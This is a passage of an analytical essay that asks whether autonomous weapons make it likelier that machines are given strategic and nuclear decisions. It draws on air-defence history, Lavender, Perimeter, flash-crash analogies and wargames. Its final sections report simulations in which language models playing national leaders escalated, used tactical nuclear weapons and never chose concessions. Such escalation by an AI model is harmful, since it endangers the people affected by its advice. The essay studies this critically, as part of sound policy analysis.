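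People find it much easier to make a machine effective than to make it respect what matters. The drone's makers could specify a propane tank as a target, but they did not specify, and perhaps could not have specified, all the circumstances in which the drone should turn away. AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. It would remain even if a machine recognised every relevant consideration. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to favour any single action, even after someone has weighed them all. A commander who has to weigh destroying a fuel store against the danger to the homes beside it may be in that position. In such cases, engineers have no correct answer to build in, whether they work on weapons or on general-purpose AI.

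The other similarity concerns people more than machines. Safety researchers and campaigners would both recognise Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's soldier, who presses the button when the light comes on. Chin and colleagues describe the same failure on an assembly line. If the process is too complicated for the person overseeing it, that person ends up doing nothing, which is predictable from the way the managers arranged the work. They also warn that people who rely on AI tools for long enough start to defer to them. This is especially dangerous with strategic goals, because it can take years to notice that a goal is bad. Such deference is close to passive loss of control, and it is much more relevant to software that recommends targets to an officer than to the Molniya, because the Molniya's designers left no person in a position to defer to it.

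## Does delegating targeting make larger delegations more likely?

The causal claim is that armed forces that let machines choose targets become more likely to let them make larger decisions, up to whether to start a war or launch nuclear weapons. This could be true even though drones and AI agents fail in different ways, just as building a road makes a suburb more likely even though roads and suburbs have little in common.

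The claim that delegating targeting makes larger delegations more likely is a slippery-slope argument. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, described this type of argument on his blog in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*. Someone who argues this way grants that a first step may be harmless, or even good, but opposes it because it makes a much worse step more likely. The two steps are easy to tell apart, so the argument depends on how people will behave after taking the first. Humanitarian campaigners hardly need it, because they oppose autonomous weapons for what the weapons do now. It matters most to people who could tolerate homing drones but fear a machine that can start a war.

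For the argument to work, delegating targeting must also raise the chance of delegating strategic authority by enough to matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of some state giving machines strategic authority is 10% without autonomous weapons and 11% with them. Fear of strategic delegation would then be reasonable, but even a perfect ban on the weapons would only lower the chance from 11% to 10%. The comparison must also hold other factors constant, including military rivalry, which may drive both developments separately.

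### Four ways down a slope

Volokh's 2003 article, *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, treats slippery-slope arguments, often dismissed as fallacies, as claims that may be true or false depending on whether some mechanism connects the steps. Four of the mechanisms he discusses could plausibly apply to armed forces.

Delegating targeting may make later delegations cheaper. Volokh's example of this effect, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, is gun registration, which makes it cheaper for a government to confiscate guns because it knows where they are. An army that has automated one task already has labelled pictures of targets, data links, staff who can test the software, and lawyers who have approved something similar, all of which make it cheaper to automate a similar task. Engineers who have trained a drone to recognise propane tanks can train it to recognise lorries for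 little extra money, but pictures of propane tanks don't help with judging whether an enemy government is bluffing. Decision-support systems have wider uses because they need a network that gathers intelligence from many places and presents it to commanders, and the same network could later carry advice about larger questions.

Delegating targeting may also change attitudes, since people tend to infer that a common practice is acceptable. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh quotes a columnist who wanted to ban guns altogether and supported a ban on assault weapons mainly because it would get the public used to regulation. Officers who have watched software pick targets well for twenty years may see less reason to keep it out of campaign planning. They may instead become more reluctant to delegate if the software shoots down their own aircraft.

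A third mechanism is tolerance of small changes. People who would resist a large change may let a series of small ones pass, because none seems worth a fight. Volokh suggests in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* that anyone who does fight risks looking like a fanatic. An officer who objected to an upgrade that cut an operator's time to react from ten seconds to eight would probably be seen that way.

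Volokh lists three common objections, including the obvious one that people who can tell the two steps apart now should be able to do so later. This objection is quite strong for nuclear launch, because everyone can see the difference between a president and a computer giving the order. It is much weaker for the work that leads up to the order, such as sorting radar signals and ranking options, where no particular step looks like the one to refuse.

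The last mechanism is political momentum. When a movement wins, politicians and donors conclude that it is strong, so they support its next proposal and its opponents lose heart. A successful drone programme could likewise give its supporters inside a defence ministry larger budgets and a reputation for being right.

### Competition as the driving force

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sets out a detailed chain from autonomous weapons to catastrophe. The paper came from the Center for AI Safety, which also organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. It describes autonomous weapons as a possible "on-ramp" to several kinds of catastrophe, rather than a catastrophe in themselves.

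In the chain Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, armies adopt AI for military advantage, because it helps commanders make sense of more information than people can absorb. Combat then speeds up, which makes the people in it less useful and AI more necessary. Leaders have to choose between keeping their authority and keeping up with the enemy. The paper illustrates this with a story in which officials stress for years that a human must stay in the loop, and then gradually phase the human out. The officials know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Eventually one system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's systems respond.

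In this story, leaders can see the danger clearly and still give up decisions they would rather keep. In the paper's example, a leader might estimate that greater autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI weapons, and that holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removed the risk of defeat altogether, a leader who cared only about those two outcomes would automate unless the catastrophe of losing control seemed more than about ten times as bad as defeat. Most people would surely say that human extinction is far worse than that. But if the enemy is going to automate anyway, holding back removes only part of the risk of catastrophe, which strengthens the case for automating.

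The paper's percentages are invented, and its evidence for the later steps is thin. Its main example of automatic retaliation is MonsterMind, a system for detecting and blocking cyberattacks that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing. The paper reports a suggestion that MonsterMind might one day strike back without human involvement. That shows interest in automatic retaliation only as a possibility and only in cyberspace.

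The story is also weak evidence that delegating targeting leads to larger delegations, because it doesn't involve autonomous weapons. Officials give AI systems intelligence about their opponents and ask for the best plan. The advice turns out to be good, so the officials give the systems more influence. Competition would push leaders towards strategic delegation in this way even if a treaty had abolished autonomous weapons. The story therefore supports the suspicion that military rivalry separately causes both autonomous weapons and strategic delegation.

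Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest one way the weapons themselves could lead to larger delegations. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers faces less opposition at home, so it may start more wars, and leaders feel pressure to delegate during wars. This is plausible, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine has involved enormous numbers of both drones and casualties, so drones have not yet kept casualties low in a large war. Leaders also have a selfish reason to resist the later steps. A general may gladly let software sort targets, because the work is tedious, but politicians have worked hardest to get the power to decide on war and are unlikely to hand it over merely because that would be efficient.

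### What happened in air defence

Air defence is the best place to look for evidence that one delegation leads to another, because armies have been automating it for about half a century. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. They recorded how fast each system could react, how many targets it could track and how successive upgrades changed it. They also examined several cases in which such systems destroyed the wrong aircraft.

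Bode and Watts found that operators who once controlled the weapons have, in stages, become mostly supervisors. With many short-range systems in automatic mode, operators have about six seconds between detection and firing. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate, that accepts a very small role for the operator. The norm grew through upgrades, without any government announcing it, while diplomats at the United Nations were still debating how much human control the law should require. An essay at E-International Relations similarly predicts that small changes in the practice of remote warfare generally are likely to alter the norms on the use of force.

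The campaigners themselves provide some support for this. Bode and Watts quote answers that Stop Killer Robots published in 2020 about its proposed treaty, which said that systems such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships, seem to fall within meaningful human control. The coalition reasoned that these systems work within tight limits, fire at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Perhaps long familiarity had made an automatic gun look acceptable. But these are good reasons and they do not apply to a drone that hunts people, so the coalition may simply have been able to tell the two apart.

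The history of the American Patriot missile system gives much clearer evidence of attitudes changing. According to official figures released after the Gulf War of 1991, Patriots destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional inquiry put the success rate below 9%. Over the next twelve years, according to Bode and Watts, the army became so confident in the system's automatic mode that it reduced crews' training and experience. Volokh calls this type of slope "erroneous evaluation", in which people misjudge how well the first step worked and so support the next.

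During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, and on 2 April Patriots shot down an American F-18. Three airmen died in the two shootings. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, partly because its criteria covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also malfunctioned, a problem already seen in training exercises. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training. The two shootings made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign.

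In a 2017 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, an army that cuts its training budget can delegate a decision to a machine without intending to.

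The army's response to the shootings is evidence against the slope. New rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before they fired. This weakened missile defence, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such consultation, and Hawley wrote that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". The army found that it had delegated too much and took authority back within weeks, in the middle of a war. It probably helped that Iraq's air force was too weak to exploit the delay. A country under heavy missile attack would find the same decision much harder.

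People who favour military autonomy can also fairly object that human judgement has a poor record in air defence. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators concluded that its Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread what it showed them. A commentary at War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes gives worse results, for example when a ship has to defend itself faster than anyone can react. Bode and Watts instead blame cases like the Vincennes on how such systems divide the work between people and machines, which leaves operators with a task that is too hard. Both points may be true. Some delegations are improvements, and anyone who argues that every delegation leads to disaster has to explain why people could not keep the good ones and refuse the rest.

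The catalogue is limited as evidence that one delegation leads to larger ones. Bode and Watts worked from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and describe their entries as indicative. Armies keep their rules of engagement secret, and may seldom use a system's automatic mode even where it has one. The shootings Bode and Watts studied in detail were failures that attracted attention, and routine engagements might look different. They also did not compare countries to see whether those with more automated air defences went on to automate anything else. Their study gives good reason to believe that delegation deepens within air defence, but little evidence on whether it spreads to other kinds of decision.

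### Lavender

Lavender is the best-known case of human checks shrinking in a decision-support system. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about nine times in ten. About two weeks into the war, commanders approved its general use. One officer said that after the approval he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

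The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers who contradict this are anonymous, but six with direct experience are better evidence than one. If they are right, a careful test of the system led to much less careful use of it. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked as militants, and checking only whether a target was male would catch few of the errors involving men.

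At least two of Volokh's mechanisms seem to have operated here. The test changed the commanders' attitude to the system, and once the database existed, finding each further target took almost no work. But the commanders had also decided to go after junior militants in large numbers and, according to the same officers, to accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each one. That policy required more targets than any staff of human analysts could have found. A commander with a different policy could have used the same software to find a few hundred people and spent a day on each.

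Lavender made the same kind of decision many more times, with less human attention to each, but it was not given larger decisions. Israel's leaders still decided when to fight and when to stop, and nobody has reported that they delegated those choices to software. Lavender also most resembles intelligence databases and did not develop from autonomous weapons, and by the officers' account people carried out the strikes. It is therefore good evidence that people can keep a formal role while exercising almost no judgment, but poor evidence that homing drones lead to larger delegations.

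### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is creating an institution that could give autonomous weapons political momentum. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have some of the powers of a separate armed service, and that the army, navy and air force are introducing career paths for specialists in autonomy. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

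Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable set by an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

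By 2030, thousands of officers could depend on the success of unmanned systems for promotion, and a four-star general could be arguing for those systems in every budget. People whose careers depend on a technology seldom recommend using less of it. Momentum usually develops this way in large organisations, and it makes a later retreat from autonomous weapons less likely.

However, the command's mission is to build and supply cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Many such systems are remotely piloted, so they are not autonomous weapons, and the memo does not give the command or its machines any role in strategic decisions. Its commander would gain influence from having more drones but nothing from letting software decide whether the United States goes to war, and might well resist that as a threat to the command's authority. The command was also only a plan in early December 2026, so there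 is no record yet of what it leads to.

### Decades of automatic guns

The Phalanx, in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles on its own. By one estimate that Bode and Watts cite, customers have bought about 850 of them. The Soviet navy's AK-630M, a similar gun, entered service in 1979. None of the navies that bought these guns is known to have let a machine decide to begin a battle or a war, though they are the obvious place to look for larger delegations if delegating targeting reliably leads to them.

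Several features of the guns make it easy to delegate no further. A person has to switch on the automatic mode, the gun works only within set parameters, and it protects a single ship against objects that are almost certainly hostile. Sailors have had no reason to extend its authority, because a gun that is very good at hitting missiles can't help with other decisions.

Someone who believes the causal claim can reply that the record of naval guns is weak evidence against it, because for most of those decades no machine could have made a strategic decision sensibly, so nobody was tempted to let one. Now that AI systems can give strategic advice, the same habits of trust might have much larger effects. This reply is fair, but it changes the claim. The new danger would come mainly from machines that can give strategic advice, and acceptance of automatic weapons would be at most a contributing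 factor. And even before these systems existed, crude machines could have taken over one strategic decision, nuclear retaliation, which needs little intelligence if the only question is whether bombs have gone off.

### Where the nuclear pledges stand

If delegating targeting leads to larger delegations, letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons would be one of the last, and governments have said they will not go that far. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over that decision. Russia was not a party to either statement.

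The first statement covers the actions that inform a decision, which would include early warning and intelligence analysis, while the agreement with China mentions only the decision. This difference matters for the slope because a government could keep that agreement and still give its president a warning that software had detected, checked and summarised, along with a recommendation and eight minutes to consider it.

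These promises were still only political statements in late 2026. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have fairly easily disavowed the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that still needs operational safeguards. Arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. In December the association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that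 the three largest nuclear powers planned to talk. Those talks could make the promises firmer if the three governments choose to include AI.

Meanwhile, AI is entering the systems around the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that this was already happening without the safety frameworks to manage it, and called for reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could improve how these systems process and check information and present it to decision-makers.

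A serious worry here is that small changes will be tolerated, because no single upgrade to a warning display would look like giving up control of nuclear weapons. Perry World House argues, somewhat reassuringly, that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will go on changing for years, not months, though governments may not reach one. This route to strategic delegation consists of improvements to warning systems, which a country with no autonomous weapons could make, so it does not support the claim that drones lead to such delegation.

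### Perimeter

The Soviet Union delegated part of its largest strategic decision, whether to launch a nuclear retaliation, without drones or anything people would now call AI. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

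On their account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It would check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a working link to the high command. If it detected explosions and the link was dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviets also considered a fully automatic version, with no officers, but rejected it.

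Fear of a rival led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter and delegate a decision that it would much rather have kept. This supports Hendrycks and his co-authors on an important point and contradicts any critic who says that no state would do such a thing. But the delegation did not depend on earlier trust in machines that selected targets. Both the Soviet Union and the United States had automatic naval guns when the Soviets built Perimeter, yet the United States is not known to have built an equivalent. The difference seems to have come from how much each government feared losing its leaders in a first strike, not from how far each had automated its weapons.

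The details also suggest that leaders limit what they delegate. The Soviet leadership gave up its authority only for the case in which it would be dead, and even then wanted people to make the last decision. The system may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait to see whether a warning is real. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it had malfunctioned. Hendrycks and his co-authors use this case to argue that an AI in Petrov's place could have started a nuclear war, though that would depend on what the AI was like.

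### Which steps have a mechanism

The evidence supports the claim that delegating one targeting decision leads to delegating more of the same kind. The Patriot and Lavender cases show people trusting a system more after it appears to succeed, and then checking it less. The short-range air defences show how a series of upgrades can leave an operator with six seconds to act. Militaries can reverse this process, as happened with Patriot in 2003, but usually only after an embarrassing loss.

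The next step is for software to shape the information behind strategic decisions, which is already happening in nuclear early warning. Autonomous weapons could plausibly contribute to this step, but a connection has not been established. Decision-support systems are a likelier link than drones because they accustom senior commanders to machine advice and use the kind of network that could carry more of it.

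The causal claim assumes its last step, which is the one catastrophic-risk advocates care about most. Perimeter shows that a state may delegate even nuclear retaliation, but fear of a first strike was enough to produce that result without any autonomous weapons. Showing that the weapons add to the danger would require a case in which a government automated a strategic decision and justified it by citing how well its autonomous weapons had performed. No such case is known. One could still appear, since machines capable of strategic advice are so new, and it may be reasonable to give that possibility some weight. But someone whose main aim is to keep machines out of strategic decisions would do better to start with early warning and the software that advises commanders than with a ban on homing drones.

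## Would fighting at machine speed push people out of strategic decisions?

A government could lose control of a war without ever deciding to hand strategy to a machine, because the fighting might move too fast for anyone to direct. This version of the causal claim requires that opposing weapons react to each other within seconds and that neither side can safely slow down. It does not depend on generals learning to trust software over many years. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists "flash wars", a name taken from a stock-market crash, among the dangers that people expect from military AI.

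### How a skirmish could outrun its commanders

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, each programmed to fire if attacked. One drone turns sharply to confuse the other navy's tracking software. The software classifies the turn as the start of an attack, so one of that navy's drones fires, and the first navy's drones fire back. Within two minutes, each side has lost thirty drones, one side has also lost a patrol boat and its crew, and the admirals are only beginning to hear about it.

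Strategists would call this inadvertent escalation, in which a side does what it meant to do but the enemy treats it as a far more serious step. Every drone in the strait worked, so this was not an accident like a missile launching because of a faulty circuit.

Both navies had reasons to build their drones this way. Aguirre pointed out in 2020 that an enemy can exploit a weapon whose behaviour it can predict, so designers want weapons that improvise. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he also describes a competition over speed, in which each side tries to observe, interpret, decide and act faster than the other. A person is the slowest part of that cycle. He thinks the likely result is weapons that react to each other in ways nobody could have foreseen and too quickly for anyone to step in.

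Pausing then becomes dangerous. An admiral who orders the drones to hold fire for five minutes to call the other side will lose them if the enemy's drones keep shooting. Both sides may want to stop, but neither can quickly verify that the other has stopped, so neither dares to stop first. Aguirre finds this especially worrying because armed forces would come to see the ability to hold back as a weakness.

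This account is convincing about the first few minutes of the fight in the strait, but less so about what follows. Small drones carry little fuel and few munitions, and once these run out, somebody has to send more. The fight becomes a war only if the machines also control larger weapons, or if people respond to the losses by ordering a larger attack. In the second case, people still make the strategic decision, though angrily and with poor information.

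### What the flash crash shows about war

On 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of sales by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, and their programs then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

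The resemblance to the strait is real, because each program followed its instructions and the harm came from interactions that nobody had planned or could follow as they happened.

But the crash also ended in a way that a war could not. The exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two navies at war have no authority above them that can stop both at once, and no one can undo the sinking of a ship. A hotline is the nearest equivalent to the trading halt, but two people would have to agree while the drones were still firing. Many traders also protected themselves that afternoon by switching off their programs, but a navy that switched off its drones might lose the strait.

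In another respect, the analogy makes war look more dangerous than it is. An order to sell costs almost nothing and arrives in milliseconds, whereas a drone has to fly to its target. A navy could also adopt a version of the exchange's automatic halt, such as requiring its drones to stop firing after a certain number of shots until an officer renews their permission. The navy would give up some advantage in a long fight, but it would not need the enemy's consent.

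### From fast fighting to nuclear decisions

Fast fighting could affect nuclear decisions even if no drone came near a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might therefore loosen its launch rules in advance. It could adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warheads have landed, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing officers before a crisis starts to launch on their own. Fear of a fast defeat can lead to these changes even if the enemy's machines are not that fast.

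Launch on warning and pre-delegation both leave the decision to people. Launch on warning gives a president a few minutes to decide based on warnings on a screen, while pre-delegation lets other people make the choice. Speed would therefore push presidents out of the decision, or leave them too little time to think, sooner than it would push people out altogether.

Horowitz also gives several reasons why governments might not do either. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, especially over nuclear weapons. Their war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not be an entirely new problem. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could even give them more time to think. He expects a state's behaviour to depend mostly on whether it believes enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A country with submarines that nobody can find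 can wait before it responds, so it will be less tempted to take risks with automation than one that fears losing everything in an hour.

This makes the danger much less general than talk of machine-speed war suggests. It would be greatest for states with small or exposed nuclear arsenals, and for states that run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems. If the systems are shared, a fast attack on ordinary radars and communications could threaten the nuclear forces even if the attacker did not intend this. But Horowitz thinks the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Armed forces have only begun to bring recent AI into their nuclear systems.

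### How small a risk would be too much?

Aguirre tries to make an argument that doesn't need such evidence. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that machines can save soldiers' lives by fighting in their place. He replies that even a very small rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit.

Suppose that a war fought by people would kill N soldiers, and that autonomous weapons would save them all. A nuclear war would kill M people, and its probability is p if people do the fighting and q if machines do. The expected number of deaths is then N + pM with soldiers and qM with machines. Machines therefore increase expected deaths if q − p, the added chance of nuclear war, is greater than N/M. If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, that threshold is one in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

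He takes M to be between one and seven billion and cites estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. He then supposes autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth. At the low end of both ranges, the chance goes from 0.5% to 0.55%, which adds half a million expected deaths, and at the high end it goes from 20% to 22%, which adds about 140 million.

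One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who also doubted Aguirre's scenario of a shipping container full of killer drones, replied that Aguirre had counted too few of the lives saved. State-based conflicts were killing 87,000 people a year at the time. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths for thirty years, it would save about 650,000 lives. That is thirteen times the 50,000 in the example above, and it is easier to compare with the estimates of nuclear war because it covers roughly the same decades. For each figure, the table shows how many percentage points of added risk would cancel out the lives saved.

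| Lives saved | Nuclear war kills 1 billion | Nuclear war kills 4 billion | Nuclear war kills 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 650,000 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

The critic's larger figure therefore changes little. He accepted that a rise of a tenth in the chance of nuclear war would still outweigh the lives saved, though he considered such a rise too pessimistic. But if the present chance is 10%, even 0.065 percentage points is a relative increase of less than 1%. Anyone who thinks autonomous weapons make nuclear war noticeably more likely should accept Aguirre's conclusion, whichever estimate of lives saved they prefer.

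The conclusion depends on the assumption that q is greater than p. The critic argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start. If he is right, autonomous weapons could make nuclear war less likely, and by the same arithmetic, reducing its probability by 0.005 percentage points would be worth as much as saving the lives of 50,000 soldiers. He also noticed a tension in the case against the weapons. Campaigners say that states will use them freely because nobody can tell who sent them, but a government that does not know who attacked it cannot retaliate at once.

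No one can measure a change of a few thousandths of a percentage point in the chance of an event that has never happened. The calculation is still useful, because it shows that small effects on escalation matter more than large effects on soldiers' lives. But it applies equally to hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and anything else that might slightly change the odds of nuclear war. It can't show whether autonomous weapons raise or lower those odds, and most of the available evidence on that question comes from games.

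### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, used a wargame to study autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, software may record that a shot was fired without recognising, as a captain might, that it was deliberately aimed wide as a warning.

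Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. A commander who visibly switches a fleet to automatic signals to the enemy that an attack will bring a response that nobody can be persuaded to call off. Kenneth Payne of King's College London mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. People might therefore hand a decision to machines deliberately, to frighten an opponent, rather than because events moved too fast for them.

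RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can show that something may happen but not how often. Campaigners have nevertheless relied heavily on it. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, argues that the weapons cause escalation. It quotes the game first, then a UN research institute that agreed with RAND and an American commission on AI that acknowledged the possibility. These two bodies add authority, but the page cites no second experiment.

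Experiments by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg point the other way. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. A fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Every other detail was the same, and each team had thirty minutes to recommend a response.

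All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. Those four preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Their players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

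Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

These results support the critic's view that an incident is less likely to escalate if nobody dies in it. But the teams played against a script, so Katunia never responded to what they did, and the drones were remotely piloted and unarmed. States may also start more fights if each one seems less risky. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft, and according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. The risk of nuclear war depends on the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one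 escalates. If drones doubled the number of clashes but made each one less than half as likely to escalate, the total risk would fall.

People decided how to respond to the lost drone, which is the most important difference from machine-speed war. They had time to notice that nobody had died and to conclude that a machine was not worth a war. A weapon that automatically fires back at whatever shot down its neighbour gives nobody that time. RAND's result and Lin-Greenberg's are therefore compatible. Replacing crews with machines may calm a crisis if people still choose the reply, but the benefit may disappear once the reply is automatic too. This is an argument for restricting automatic retaliation, a narrower measure than banning autonomous weapons.

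### Games between language models

Since 2024, researchers have also simulated crises in which language models play the leaders. These experiments are relevant to a later stage of the continuum argument, in which commanders ask AI systems for strategic advice.

The first well-known set of wargames, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, lists the five models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base (an early version of GPT-4), Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Each made military or foreign-policy decisions for an invented country, while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early in the games. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear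 actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

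*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The thirty available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected side was told that this was an accident.

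*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

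The result that seems closest to machine-speed war concerns deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of the games. The deadline was a number of turns, and Payne does not describe the model as having less time for each decision. The deadline made a losing position final, so the experiment provides some evidence about desperation but very little about speed. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

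Other researchers have found much less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions. They varied 151 scenarios by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

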